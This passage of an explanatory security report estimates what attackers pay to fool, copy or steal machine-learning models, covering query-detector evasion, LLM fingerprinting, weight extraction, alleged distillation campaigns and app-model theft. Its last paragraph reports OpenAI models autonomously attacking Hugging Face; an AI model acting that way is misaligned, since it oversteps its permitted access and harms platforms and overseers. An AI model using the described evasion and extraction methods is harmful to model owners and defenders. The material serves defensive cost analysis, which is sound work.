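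Facebook's spam defense shows how much such secrecy can add to the attacker's work. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company Meta, describe four layers that a post must pass. The first looks for automation and stops anyone who sends many queries in a short time. The second checks whether the account legitimately obtained its permission to post, since spammers often use fake or stolen accounts. The third compares the account's activity with that of normal users. The fourth uses models to examine the content of the post, which is the part that most research papers study.

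A blocked spammer typically cannot tell which layer caught them. In an invented example, suppose the spammer has five possible disguises for each of four layers, and only one disguise per layer works. If Facebook named the layer, each failure would rule out one disguise there, and the spammer would succeed after at most 16 failures. Without that information, each failure rules out only one of 625 combinations, so the spammer could fail 624 times before succeeding. If the spammer loses a fake account with every failure, they may lose 39 times as many accounts before finding the disguises that work.

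The real system is more complicated than this example, which mostly makes the spammer's task harder. Facebook may respond to a suspicious post by banning the user, removing the post, requiring proof that the user is human, or waiting. The same post can get different responses, so the spammer has to repeat tests to be sure of a result. Layers also pass information about suspicious activity to each other, and a suspicious account may get a lower posting limit without notice. Apruzzese and colleagues do not report how many attempts real spammers need, but they warn that simple tactics can still defeat a complicated system. The phishers who blurred or cropped logos got past a hidden detector without studying it in detail.

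An attacker may also need information about a hidden system that they have no way to collect. Eykholt and colleagues examine a published attack on a model that flags improper access to patient records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who knows part of the hospital's access log. In one version, that part is 24,749 entries, or 30% of a week's total. A physician sees about 20 patients a day, so one who worked all seven days would observe about 140 entries and have to work out more than 24,600 others. IT staff could see the log, but Eykholt and colleagues point out that an attacker with the staff's help could bypass the model altogether.

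Survey evidence suggests that such limits are common. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) asked 271 AI practitioners how their organizations use AI. Outsiders often had restricted access to the models and training data, and the paper concludes that research on black-box evasion and model theft assumes unrealistic numbers of queries. But practitioners may not know about all the access outsiders have. Proofpoint, for example, unintentionally gave researchers its scores in email headers. Published research can't establish how common the limits are either, because only 20% of the 88 papers from leading security conferences that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed included experiments on real systems.

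### The risk of being noticed

An attacker also risks being noticed during reconnaissance, and this risk does not necessarily rise with the time or money spent. Reading a company's research papers can take days and alert nobody, whereas a burst of queries may cost a few cents and get the account blocked.

Eykholt and colleagues measured how conspicuous the queries are. They trained an ordinary version of an image classifier and a version hardened against adversarial examples, then attacked each version 100 times with each of two methods. Each attack started from a random image that the model had classified correctly. Without monitoring, every attack succeeded. The black-box attack averaged 63 queries against the ordinary model and 72 against the hardened one.

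The attacker then had to fool the model before one of three simple detectors raised an alarm. The detectors compare each query with the previous 50 and raise the alarm if two are too similar. Depending on the detector and the model, the black-box attack set off the alarm first in 66 to 92 of 100 trials, after an average of 17 to 34 queries. The detectors work because this kind of attack repeatedly sends the same image with slight changes. They also caught most of the white-box attacks, but this matters less because those attacks can run offline.

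One of the detectors raised no false alarms on three collections of ordinary inputs, the largest of which contained 117,577 photographs of landmarks. But those were research datasets, and real customers may submit the same file twice.

An attacker can hide from a detector by mixing in harmless queries. With 35 of them between suspicious rounds, the black-box attack on the hardened model succeeded in 23 trials instead of 13, and the successful attempts took an average of 110 rounds instead of 3. With longer gaps, the attack almost always succeeded. Since the attack needs about 15 suspicious rounds when there is no detector, hiding them this way would take more than 500 rounds. The attacker also has to guess in advance how far back the detector looks, and guessing too low leads to detection. Spreading the queries over several accounts would help unless the defender compares queries across users.

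Some queries are riskier than others, because an input that a security system flags as malicious can lead to a block or a human investigation. Eykholt and colleagues note that research usually counts all queries equally. They cite attacks designed to avoid flagged inputs, but even these attacks needed a few hundred of them.

Identifying a language model takes few queries, so it should be harder to notice if the questions seem normal. When Li and colleagues ran the *LLMmap* questions through commonly used safety filters, one filter flagged four of the eight as attempts to break the model's rules. Another filter, which blocks questions unrelated to the service, rejected 133 of 144, but only 3 of the 54 questions that Li and colleagues had written to suit each service.

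*Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs*, by the security company GreyNoise, describes a campaign that began on December 28, 2025 and probed more than 73 model endpoints (addresses at which a program can query a model) from two IP addresses, in 80,469 sessions over eleven days. The most common messages were "hi" and a question about how many states the United States has. GreyNoise thinks the senders wanted to identify the models without raising alerts, and were looking for badly configured servers that would give them access to commercial models. However, the two IP addresses were already linked to attempts to exploit more than 200 known vulnerabilities, according to Security Boulevard's *Attackers Probing Popular LLMs Looking for Access to APIs* (2026). In a similar campaign, described in Zenity Labs' *Scanning for AI*, security services had already flagged nine of the ten busiest addresses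 as suspicious or malicious.

Being noticed matters more to an attacker who has invested in one target than to someone who scans the whole internet, who can move on to the next server and may lose little. The spammer from the earlier example, who studied each filter first, made an average profit of only $600 per target. Suppose some defenders notice the study and repair the weakness. If the spammer learns of the repair before building the attack, the average profit falls to zero once defenders notice about 11% of the studies. If the spammer learns of it only after spending $15,000 to build the attack, the profit falls to zero at about 5%.

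## What does it cost to copy a model by querying it?

An attacker who knows which model a service runs can try to copy it by querying it repeatedly. This costs from a few dollars to, on a rough estimate, millions, because the term "model theft" covers very different results. Some researchers have recovered part of a model's weights. Others have trained a small model to imitate a large one on a single task, such as answering questions about a text. AI companies also accuse rivals of collecting millions of answers from a leading model to improve a competing one across many tasks.

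*JudgeStealer* (2026), a paper on copying a language model's ability to grade answers, separates component extraction, which recovers weights or details of the design, from functionality extraction, which produces a model that behaves like the target. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) draws on earlier research to distinguish accuracy from fidelity. A copy has high accuracy if it performs a task as well as the target does, and high fidelity if it gives the same answers as the target on all inputs, including the wrong answers. Accuracy is enough for a company that wants a cheap translation service, but a spammer who copies a spam filter to find its mistakes needs fidelity.

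### Recovering exact weights

An exact copy of a small model was already cheap ten years ago. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues studied online services that train a model on a customer's data and then answer queries to it. They trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and a smaller provider, BigML, and tried to copy them using only queries.

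Some of the targets used logistic regression, which turns the features of an input into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

Here x is the list of features, w holds one weight per feature, and β is a constant. Rearranging gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β

The attacker can calculate the left side from the answer, and the right side is linear in the unknown weights, so each query supplies one equation. A model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 random queries are almost always enough to solve for all of them. The spam filters that Lowd and Meek attacked had almost 290,000 features. If the filters had returned precise probabilities, about 290,000 queries would have revealed every weight. That is not many more than the median of 261,000 queries it took to disguise a single email from one of the filters.

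The equations do not work for decision trees, which put each input through a series of tests until it reaches an end point. BigML returned a confidence value with each prediction, which often differs between end points. Tramèr and colleagues used this value to tell which end point an input had reached, and mapped the tree by changing one feature at a time.

| Service | Type of model | Training data | Queries | Time |
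|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Adult | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | German Credit | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | Steak Survey | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

All four copies agreed with their targets on every input the researchers tested. BigML's minimum price for a thousand queries ranged from 10 cents to $5, depending on the customer's subscription, so the longest of these attacks would have cost about 40 cents to $20 at those prices. When a service returned only its prediction, without a confidence value, the researchers needed up to 100 times as many queries, but their copies still matched several types of model on more than 99% of possible inputs. At Google's minimum price at the time, 400,000 queries would have cost $200.

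These methods do not extend to today's language models. Carlini and colleagues explain that the best methods for copying neural networks exactly work by changing an input slightly and measuring how the output changes, which is impractical when the input is text. Language models also contain components that the older methods cannot handle, and they are orders of magnitude larger than any model researchers have copied exactly. Carlini and colleagues therefore tried to copy only the last layer.

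A language model writes by choosing one token after another from a fixed vocabulary. Just before each choice, it has condensed the text so far into a list of h numbers. The length of this list is the model's hidden size, or width. The last layer multiplies the list by a table of weights, W, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = W × (list of h numbers)

The vocabulary is much larger than the width. In the smallest of Meta's LLaMA models, the width is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so the model calculates all 32,000 scores in each answer from only 4,096 numbers.

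A small example shows why this reveals the width. Suppose the width is two and the vocabulary has five tokens. Every set of five scores is then a mixture of the same two columns of W, in proportions that depend on the prompt. Once the attacker has two sets that are not multiples of each other, every later set is a combination of those two. For a real model, the attacker collects sets of scores until each new one is a combination of those already collected, and the number of independent sets is the width.

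Because computers round their results, later answers always look slightly independent of earlier ones. Carlini and colleagues therefore measure how much each independent direction contributes and look for a sudden drop. They tested the method on six open models whose widths they knew. For five of them, the estimate was within one of the true width. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the method gave 757 instead of 768, and closer inspection showed that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

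The attacker can also recover W from the same answers, but only up to an unknown transformation. In the tiny example, the attacker learns which plane the answers lie on, but not which two axes the model uses for positions on it.

Most of the expense came from limits on what the services returned. OpenAI's interface showed probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. By using both features, the researchers could learn about four scores per query. Copying the whole layer of a model the size of the smallest LLaMA requires 4,096 sets of 32,000 scores, or 131 million scores, which takes about 33 million queries. Finding just the layer's width requires slightly more than 4,096 scores from each set, which takes about 4.2 million queries.

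| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The paper's headline figure of under $20 covers the recovered layers of ada and babbage. OpenAI confirmed the widths of all four models and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The other well-known figure, under $2,000, is an estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct alone. The researchers calculated it from the model's size and did not carry out the extraction, to protect the weights. The estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 is four times as high. Both estimates allow for up to 400 million queries, which would take 46 days at an assumed rate of 100 per second.

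The last layer is a small part of a model. It holds 1.9% of the weights in the smallest LLaMA (131 million of about 7 billion) and 0.4% in the largest, which has 65 billion. An attacker can't use the layer alone, because it only converts the list of h numbers into scores, and the rest of the model produces that list. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the method to a second layer and no immediate practical use for the recovered layer. An attacker gets something closer to reconnaissance than to a surrogate model, since a model's width gives some indication of its total size.

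Google and OpenAI both changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them, to prevent the extraction or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues do not specify what each company did, but say the changes resemble the defenses they propose. One of those defenses is to stop customers from adjusting scores and viewing probabilities in the same query. This would make the extraction about ten times more expensive, raising the $2,000 estimate to roughly $20,000.

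### Imitating one task

An attacker who only wants to predict how a large model will behave on one task doesn't need its weights. An attack that Birch and colleagues introduced in 2023 copied ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo's behavior on one task for about $50. The task was answering questions from SQuAD, a public collection of short texts with questions whose answers appear in the text. Their company, Mindgard, describes the attack in *Model Leeching* (2025).

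The researchers sent the questions and texts to ChatGPT, asked for answers in a fixed format, and discarded malformed ones. They then trained RoBERTa-Large, a much smaller and freely available model, to give the same answers. The copy's answers were identical to ChatGPT's for 73% of the questions. Against SQuAD's correct answers, the copy scored 75% for exact matches and 87% on F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words.

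The 73% match understates how similar the copy's answers are, because "in 1998" instead of "1998" counts as a failure. But the match is on only one task, and the copy has none of ChatGPT's other abilities. The $50 covers the queries, not the training run or the researchers' time. The attack also started from RoBERTa-Large, which had already learned a great deal about English from other data, and used free questions from SQuAD. An attacker interested in a less popular task would first have to find suitable inputs.

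The $50 paid for a model that resembled ChatGPT, which Birch and colleagues used to prepare an attack. Anyone who only wanted a model that answers questions could have trained one on SQuAD's own answers without paying OpenAI. *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (2025), a survey, lists attack preparation as the last of the method's four stages, after designing the prompt, generating the data and training the copy.

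Mindgard reports that an attack tuned on the copy was 11% more successful against ChatGPT than one tuned on ChatGPT directly, but does not say whether this means 11 percentage points or 11% of the original rate. For the invented spammer from earlier, each email that gets through instead of failing is worth $11, and 40% already get through. An increase of 11% of that rate, to 44.4%, would earn about 48 cents more per email and recover the $50 cost of a copy after 104 emails. An increase of 11 percentage points, to 51%, would recover it after 42. The gain might be larger or absent against a spam filter, which is a different kind of target, but a query bill of $50 would deter very few attackers.

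### Imitating a large model's abilities

Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. AI companies often distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls the technique widely used and legitimate. Anthropic and others object to competitors distilling their models without permission. In February 2026, OpenAI told American lawmakers that the Chinese company DeepSeek was using distillation to "free-ride" on its models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026).

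Later that month Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | Main abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use as an agent, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
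| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding as an agent, use and coordination of tools |

MiniMax alone accounts for almost four-fifths of the total. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, besides collecting answers to imitate, had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, which would let Claude automatically grade another model's answers during training. Anthropic attributes each campaign to a company with high confidence, based on network addresses, account data and, in some cases, observations by other companies. Its announcement does not include the underlying data.

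Anthropic discovered the MiniMax campaign while it was still under way. When Anthropic then released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A distiller who wants to keep up with the leading model has to pay for more queries with each release, much as a spammer has to renew a surrogate when the filter changes.

The alleged number of exchanges grew over the year. In a June letter to American lawmakers, Anthropic accused Alibaba of using nearly 25,000 fake accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*. In the letter, Anthropic called this the largest known attack of its kind on the company, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026) dates the exchanges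 from April 22 to June 5, or about 640,000 a day. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese labs and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a news report. It is unclear from the summary whether this figure includes the 28.8 million.

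A joint advisory from American security agencies, NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made similar accusations that month against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy.

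Some of the advisory's details are hard to reconcile. It lists models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1's first release in January. Later versions of DeepSeek's models may explain part of this, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 also came out after the stated period.

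OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, also from September 2026, describes a campaign with a narrower aim. The operators wanted the model's protected reasoning, the record of how it works through a task, which OpenAI withholds from customers. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, and had counted 15,000 suspicious users by July 28, when it stopped the operation. OpenAI links a core group of the users to people working for Moonshot AI, but is not sure that all the activity was connected. Johnson notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the link.

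### Estimating the query bill

Anthropic published the number of exchanges but not their length or price, so any estimate of the bill depends on assumptions. Providers usually charge separately for the tokens a customer sends and the tokens the model writes, which gives

cost = exchanges × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

The table applies this to three cases. The first assumes that each exchange has 1,000 input and 1,000 output tokens, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so an exchange costs 1.8 cents. The second keeps these prices but assumes 10,000 input and 4,000 output tokens, which comes to 9 cents. The third uses the same lengths as the second but raises the prices to $5 and $25 per million tokens, which comes to 15 cents. All the lengths and prices are assumptions, not figures from Anthropic.

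| Alleged campaign | Exchanges | Short exchanges | Long exchanges | Long exchanges, higher prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | $2,700 | $13,500 | $22,500 |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | $61,200 | $306,000 | $510,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | $234,000 | $1.17 million | $1.95 million |
| All three | 16.55 million | $298,000 | $1.49 million | $2.48 million |
| Alibaba, April to June | 28.8 million | $518,000 | $2.59 million | $4.32 million |
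| Alibaba, reported in September | 151 million | $2.72 million | $13.6 million | $22.7 million |

The bill for the three companies that Anthropic accused in February is between about $300,000 and $2.5 million. The length of the exchanges matters most, because long ones cost five times as much as short ones, while the higher prices add another two-thirds.

The real exchanges could be longer than this because modern models may also produce hidden reasoning. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, notes that customers pay for the tokens a model uses to reason, even when the provider hides them. If each long exchange in the middle case included another 8,000 tokens of hidden reasoning, its cost would rise from 9 to 21 cents, and the February total from $1.49 million to $3.48 million.

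When a model works as an agent, writing a program in many steps, the input grows because the customer typically resends the whole history with each step. If every step adds 2,000 tokens, the twentieth has 40,000 tokens of input, and the average over twenty steps is 21,000, twice the input assumed for a long exchange. MiniMax and Moonshot allegedly concentrated on this sort of work.

The advisory refers to billions of tokens in millions of exchanges, which suggests shorter exchanges, on the order of a thousand tokens each. The three campaigns would total 33 billion tokens if the exchanges were short and 232 billion if they were long. But the agencies' phrase is imprecise and also covers other companies and models, so it can't rule out the higher estimates.

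The companies may have paid much less than the listed prices. The NSA, CISA and the FBI say the companies saved money by buying subscriptions in bulk, and ClawBeat mentions stolen credit cards. To the extent that they did pay less, the table is a better measure of what the queries were worth to the provider than of what the distillers spent. The distillers also had to get thousands of accounts, which cost money too. In the campaign against OpenAI, the accounts may well have been the larger expense, because the 16,000 prompts would have cost $2,400 at 15 cents each, and the average user sent only four.

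The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data from distillation. At the prices in the table, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic counted would add less than half a percent to that figure. The omission would be significant only if DeepSeek sent far more queries than Anthropic counted, perhaps to other companies' models, or if the agencies mean what the data would have cost to produce without distillation. That could be far more than the query bill, since people who write or grade difficult answers are expensive.

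### How much do the copied answers contribute?

A low query bill is a bargain only if training on the answers greatly improves the attacker's model. Anthropic says the rapid progress of the accused labs depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, argues that Chinese developers make lasting gains with every new generation they distill. Anthropic's announcement includes no measurement of how much any model improved. The company also has an interest in the matter because it competes with these labs and cites their distillation as a reason to restrict chip exports to China.

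Johnson asked Moonshot AI for comment on OpenAI's accusation, but the article contains no reply. An academic center at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai objects that American companies are presenting a widely accepted industry technique as theft and a threat to national security. LawAI, a law and AI think tank outside China, also argues that "model theft" is the wrong term, because a distiller never obtains the weights or source code and the model remains a black box.

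This evidence does not show how useful the answers were, but there were too few of them to replace a large language model's initial training, which uses trillions of tokens of text. At 1,000 to 4,000 output tokens per exchange, the campaigns that Anthropic described in February produced between 17 and 66 billion tokens.

The exchanges could matter much more in the later stages, when developers train a model on examples of good answers or reward it for solving problems. These stages use far less data, and the agencies say Moonshot AI and others were trying to improve them. Even there, the number of exchanges is a poor guide to their effect. DeepSeek's 150,000 could be plenty to teach a model one narrow skill and still make little difference to its general ability.

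A distiller has to start with a capable model, as Birch and colleagues did on a much smaller scale with RoBERTa-Large. The query bill is therefore the price of improving a model the company already has. A newcomer that spent $2.5 million on queries could not turn the answers into a rival to Claude without also paying for a capable model to start from.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes an experiment that suggests the kind of answer matters as well. According to O'Shei, OpenAI trained some student models on another model's exact reasoning and others on summaries of it, using coding and defensive security tasks. The students that saw the exact reasoning did better. If this holds more widely, ordinary answers are less useful than the hidden reasoning behind them, and a few thousand prompts that reveal the reasoning may be more useful than many times as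 many that do not. But O'Shei gives no figure for the difference. The comparison also doesn't show how much students gain over a model that sees no copied output, and the argument about the Chinese labs depends on that gain.

OpenAI has also made its models' reasoning harder to extract. In its own tests, extraction attempts succeeded 54% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. If each attempt has the same chance of success, a distiller needs an average of about 500 attempts per success with GPT-6.2 Astra, up from about two with GPT-6 Astra.

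### Preparing an attack or building a product

Tramèr and colleagues give three reasons for copying a model. A customer may want to stop paying for queries. Someone may want to learn about the private data the model was trained on, which is often easier with a copy. And someone who sends spam, spreads malware or breaks into networks may use the copy to learn how to evade a model meant to detect this.

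In the last case, the copy is a surrogate, and the attacker pays for it up front. If the hypothetical spammer spent $50 on queries and did no other preparation, they would break even after 18 emails. A customer who wants free predictions is after the copy itself. Copying BigML's steak-survey model took 4,013 queries, so a customer who expected to send more than that would have saved on fees by copying it first, not counting the cost of running the copy.

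The alleged distillation campaigns belong with the customer's case. A company that distills Claude into its own model earns the money back from that model's users and doesn't need to attack Claude again. It gains nothing by copying Claude's mistakes. An attacker's copy can be useless as a product, as long as it resembles the target on the inputs the attacker plans to alter. So the $50 for one task is a better guide to the cost of preparing an attack than the millions for a broad imitation.

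A copy made as a product may also help attackers. Moonshot AI lets anyone download the weights of its Kimi models. If distillation has made Kimi respond more like Claude or GPT, an attacker could use it as a surrogate for them without paying to query them. Birch and colleagues showed that attacks can transfer from an imitation to the original, but they tested only one task and a copy trained to closely imitate one target. A model that learned from several rivals and from its developer's own data may resemble each rival much less.

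## What does it cost to obtain the model file itself?

An attacker who has the target model's weights can prepare a white-box attack on it directly, without needing a surrogate or queries. The cost of getting the file depends mainly on where the owner keeps it. A published model is free, and extracting one from a phone app may take a dollar's worth of labor. Stealing a model that never leaves a well-guarded server could require government-level funding.

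The American research institute RAND (2024) studied how companies could protect the weights of the most advanced models. Training such a model takes computing power, data and research, but RAND says that using stolen weights requires only the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts), which a thief may be able to work out from the weights, and the computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. For comparison, it cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

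### Published models

The model file is free when its developer lets anyone download the weights, as many do. Chinese companies in particular have embraced these "open-weight" models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026). If a chatbot runs on an unmodified open-weight model, the attacker pays only to identify the model, which can cost less than a cent, and to run it. Running it can be expensive because the largest models take up terabytes of storage. If the operator has trained the model further on private data, the public file is only a surrogate for the target.

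A leaked model, like a published one, is free to anyone who downloads it, though the person who leaks it may risk a job or a lawsuit. According to RAND, at least one model that ranked among the best of its day has leaked, and arguably a second. It cites press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. RAND leaves published models out of its study because there is no point in guarding one copy of a file that anyone can have.

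### Models inside phone apps

An app that has to recognize faces without an internet connection needs its model on the phone, and an attacker can install the app. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) was the first large study of how well developers protect such models. It covered 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that kept models on the phone. Of these, 602 apps (41%) left their models unprotected, so anyone could get the file by downloading and unpacking the app.

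The 41% mostly reflects the Chinese market of the time, because 1,131 of the 1,468 apps came from a single Chinese store. In that store, 66% of the apps protected their models, compared with 26% on Google Play.

Sun and colleagues also tested 82 apps that seemed to encrypt their models. They got the relevant feature to run in only 29, partly because many of the others required a local phone number or bank account, which a criminal living in the right country would have had less trouble getting. The team recovered the models from 18 of the 29 (62%, although the paper gives 66%).

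An attacker can use one stolen model against many apps, because developers often buy the same model from the same supplier. The 18 models that Sun and colleagues recovered were used in 347 apps. The most widely shared encrypted model in the study, which checks that a live person is in front of the camera, was in 81 apps. An attacker could extract it once and use it against all 81.

### What the thief saves and what the theft costs

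Sun and colleagues estimate that someone who steals a model instead of developing one saves $772,040. The sum has these parts:

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Labeling the training data | 750,000 images at $0.012 each | $9,000 |
| Salaries | 5 engineers for a year at $145,000 each | $725,000 |
| Data storage | 305 GB at $0.14 per GB per month, for 12 months | $512 |
| Computing | 1 machine at $4.284 an hour, running all year | $37,528 |
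| Total | | $772,040 |

The paper gives a combined cost of $38,040 for storage and computing, which matches its listed prices if one machine runs continuously for a year. The image count and data size come from a public collection of face photographs, not from any app in the study, so the total is the cost of a hypothetical project.

Salaries make up 94% of the cost. The total would fall to about $91,000 if two engineers finished in three months and used a quarter of the storage and computing. But labeling prices ran as high as 84 cents per item, and at that rate the labels alone would cost $630,000.

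How much a thief saves depends on what they would have done otherwise. A company that would have bought a license saves the fee. Sun and colleagues quote $50,000 to $200,000 a year for unlimited offline use of one supplier's models, or $10,000 for up to 10,000 devices. They found 60 cases of different companies using the same license, including one case in which 12 companies shared a license, and suspect many of these uses were illegal.

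Stealing the model file can also save an attacker almost nothing. According to *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025), developers commonly use free ready-made models to avoid the cost of training, and a thief may find one of those inside the app. A fraudster who only wants to fool the model saves the price of a surrogate, and imitating ChatGPT on one task cost just $50 in queries.

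The theft itself costs far less than $772,040. *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets app stores add hidden ownership marks to models, which it must first extract from their apps. Extraction took between 20 and 63 seconds per app in the five apps examined closely, even though two encrypted their models. At $62 an hour, the engineer's wage in the earlier phishing example, a minute of work costs about a dollar. The attacker must also build or find such a tool and learn to use it, but can then use it on any number of apps.

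Huang and colleagues also examined 63,121 apps from Google Play and found 403 with models in TFLite, the most widely used format for phones. These apps contained 1,345 unencrypted models and 21 encrypted ones, so more than 98% were unencrypted. In the earlier 2020 study, 77% of the distinct models on Google Play were unprotected.

Protection may not have become rarer. The newer study covered one format and the kinds of apps that use image recognition, and it found models partly by their file names, so it may have missed encrypted files with unusual names. But encryption offered less protection than before. The new tool recovered 19 of the 21 encrypted models, while the 2020 method recovered only 7.

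Attackers can run most of the model files they extract from apps. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites an automatic extraction tool that managed to run 82.73% of the models it extracted.

Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *SoK*, a survey of AI security on phones. They call theft "far from trivial" when developers use their own encryption or software, because an attacker may get the file but be unable to rebuild a working model from it. Models on phones are also usually stripped down so they can only make predictions. An attacker who wants to calculate the best alteration to an input must first convert the model back, though researchers have built tools for this too.

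The survey also points out that having the file does not let an attacker control what another person's phone camera sees. This limit matters less when the attacker is the user. Sun and colleagues found more than 100 banking and loan apps that use models on the phone to check applicants' faces against their identity cards. A fraudulent applicant holds the phone and chooses what its camera sees.

### Models on guarded servers

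Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on their own or rented servers and sell only the models' answers. RAND consulted experts to define five classes of attacker who might steal such weights, and interviewed 32 people from government, the security industry, AI companies and related fields. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses these classes unchanged.

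| Class | Typical attackers | People | Time | Maximum budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyist hackers | 1 | Several days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Individual professional hackers | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders | 10 | Several months | $1 million |
| 4 | Many foreign intelligence agencies | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, for their top priorities | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

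These figures are round numbers based on expert judgment, not prices anyone has paid for a model. The $10 million in the fourth class is what such an attacker might spend on one operation, which does not mean that a theft would cost that much or succeed. The experts agreed less about what states can do than about what weaker attackers can do, so their judgments are least certain for the largest budgets.

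RAND puts insiders in its third class of attackers, alongside criminal groups with a million dollars, because insiders already have access and are about as expensive to defend against. Insiders have much less money and expertise than those groups, so an insider may spend far less than the class's budget.

A state can spend much less on one more theft than it spent on becoming able to carry it out. RAND gives the example of a flaw in the Chrome browser that costs $500,000 to buy or discover. A state that uses the flaw against ten targets spends an average of $50,000 on each, and if it already has the flaw, that money is a sunk cost. The budgets in the table leave out what the attackers already have, which for the fifth class means infrastructure and access built up over decades that a newcomer would have to pay for first.

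Several governments could afford a serious attempt. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, so an operation at the top of the fourth class would take 1.25% to 2.5% of that budget. According to RAND, the leading countries can each carry out more than 100 operations of this class a year. Operations of the fifth class are rare even for them, and a billion dollars is more than North Korea's estimated cyber budget.

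Whether a theft is worth the money depends on what the thief wants. Ten million dollars is about an eighth of GPT-4's reported training cost, but $1 billion is five times Gemini Ultra's. A company that only wanted to avoid paying for training would have no reason to spend $1 billion on a model of that generation. Newer models may be worth more, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing used to train the most advanced models has grown about fivefold a year. A government might also value a model for reasons unrelated to its training cost.

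The spammer from the earlier examples earns $2.90 per email and would need to send about 345,000 emails to recover a million dollars. Few people who only want to fool a guarded model would pay that much when they can imitate the model for less.

### How well do the leading companies guard their weights?

RAND also defined five security levels, each of which should stop attackers of the class with the same number. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites a December 2026 *Financial Times* report that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third level. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below that level. If these ratings are right, a criminal group with a million dollars would probably fail or come close to succeeding, while a foreign intelligence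 agency with ten million would have a realistic chance.

Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But Faisal writes that Anthropic said in an August risk report that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It described sophisticated insiders and states with previously unknown attack techniques as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and added that no other leading developer did better.

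Reaching the fifth level would take more than extra security staff. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes building facilities specifically for this level, with limited connectivity and software that doesn't change.

AI may also be lowering the attacker's costs. The classes from 2024 count people and months of work. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models, acting without human direction, attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. If models can do much of the work of ten experienced hackers, a smaller group could carry out an operation of the third class, and a million dollars would pay for more.

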